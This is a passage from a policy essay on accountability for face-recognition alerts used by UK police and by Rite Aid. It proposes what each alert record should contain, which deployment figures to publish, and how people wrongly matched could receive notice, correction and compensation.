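Outsiders also learn little from some of the audits. Computer Weekly found that the published summary for South Wales and Gwent gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live recognition or investigative searches, but no specifics. The same article quotes a police statement that South Wales has had no false alerts for several years, which nobody could check from the summary. Internal audits don't make up for this, since HMICFRS found that only 12 of 43 forces could show they had done the required minimum.

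### A record that an outsider can check

An outsider needs a record of each alert to judge whether the review was adequate and who could have prevented a mistake.

| What to record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Both images, exactly as the reviewer saw them | Whether a careful person could have spotted the mistake |
| Similarity score and threshold | Whether the match was borderline |
| Software version and watchlist entry | Whether the same software or picture caused earlier mistakes |
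| Reviewer's code | Whether one person makes unusually many mistakes |
| Times of the alert, each answer and any action | How long the review took, and whether anyone acted before it finished |
| Decision, including any changed answer | Whether the score or a colleague may have swayed the reviewer |
| Reason | What the reviewer compared |
| Outcome | Who the person was, what happened to them and how long it lasted |

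The system can fill in most of this, so the reviewer adds only a decision and a short reason, and the officer adds the outcome.

The FTC's account of the pharmacy incident does not give the match score or the review time. If the score was barely above the threshold, a stricter setting might have prevented the alert. If staff had already reported false matches for that watchlist entry, whoever managed the list should have removed it. If staff called the police before opening the pictures, the company would need to find out whether they were careless or following instructions.

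Recorded times can expose a two-second review, but a reviewer can leave the pictures on the screen for 30 seconds without looking at them. Planted test pairs are a better check on attention.

Keeping every image would create a new store of innocent people's faces. A reasonable compromise is to keep both images from any match that someone acted on until the deadline for a complaint or legal claim has passed. The organisation could keep a small random sample of the other images and delete the rest quickly.

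### Figures that account for every alert

Fussey and Murray accounted for every alert they counted in the London trials: officers rejected the match, lost the person in the crowd, or stopped someone rightly or wrongly matched. Police forces could publish the same breakdown for each deployment, together with:

- the number of faces scanned, the size of the watchlist, the software and the threshold;
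- the share of alerts that reviewers rejected, and the median time they took;
- the number of stops after false matches and after matches that nobody confirmed;
- how long those stops lasted, and any search, use of force or arrest;
- reviewers' results on planted pairs, with true and false pairs shown separately;
- the number of watchlist entries found to be wrong or out of date, and any arrests they led to;
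- complaints, corrections and compensation payments.

A rejection rate means little without the results on planted pairs. Forces should also publish results by ethnic group, but they need to pool them nationally, because ten false alerts a year in one city are too few to compare across groups.

### Notice, correction and compensation

People can't challenge a match they don't know about. Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used face recognition and instructed staff not to reveal it. The FTC's order requires the company to give people written notice before or when it takes any action that could harm them, unless safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent it. The notice must include the date, time and place of the match, the action taken, how the match led to it, and where to complain. The company has seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to say whether the match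 was wrong and why.

Police can't warn a wanted man that he is on a watchlist, but an officer could hand over a similar notice at the end of a stop. The Metropolitan Police offer an email and a postal address for questions about personal data, which would be more useful to someone who had a reference number for the alert. After an investigative search, the defence should receive the images and the full candidate list, since a lawyer may otherwise never learn that the case began with a face match.

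The right correction depends on what went wrong. If the person stopped only looks like someone on the list, there is no picture of theirs to delete. Shaun Thompson could set off the same alert at another camera as long as his brother's entry remained. The force could use a better picture of the brother or require a higher match score for that entry. It could also store Thompson's picture to rule him out, but only if he agreed.

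If the wrong person is on the list, the force has to remove the entry and every copy of it. Rite Aid had to identify the companies that received its customers' images and tell them to delete the images. Police should do the same with other forces and databases, or the person may become a suspect again, as Choudhury did after an earlier mistaken arrest.

Compensation is harder to get, because a person usually has to show that someone broke a legal duty. Thompson and Robert Williams received settlements, but both had to sue first. An officer who politely stops a close lookalike for three minutes may have done nothing unlawful, even though the person stopped lost time and was perhaps embarrassed in public.

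A small fixed payment to each person wrongly stopped would avoid arguments about fault. London officers stopped six falsely flagged people in the year to September 2025, so £500 each would have cost £3,000. Someone who lost a job or a home, as Jalil Richardson says he did, would still need to make a full claim. The force could recover some of the cost from its vendor if the contract set a maximum rate of false matches.

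The payment could also tempt a force to record false matches as unconfirmed, so it should go to anyone stopped after an alert unless the force can show that the person was the one on the watchlist and that the entry was valid.
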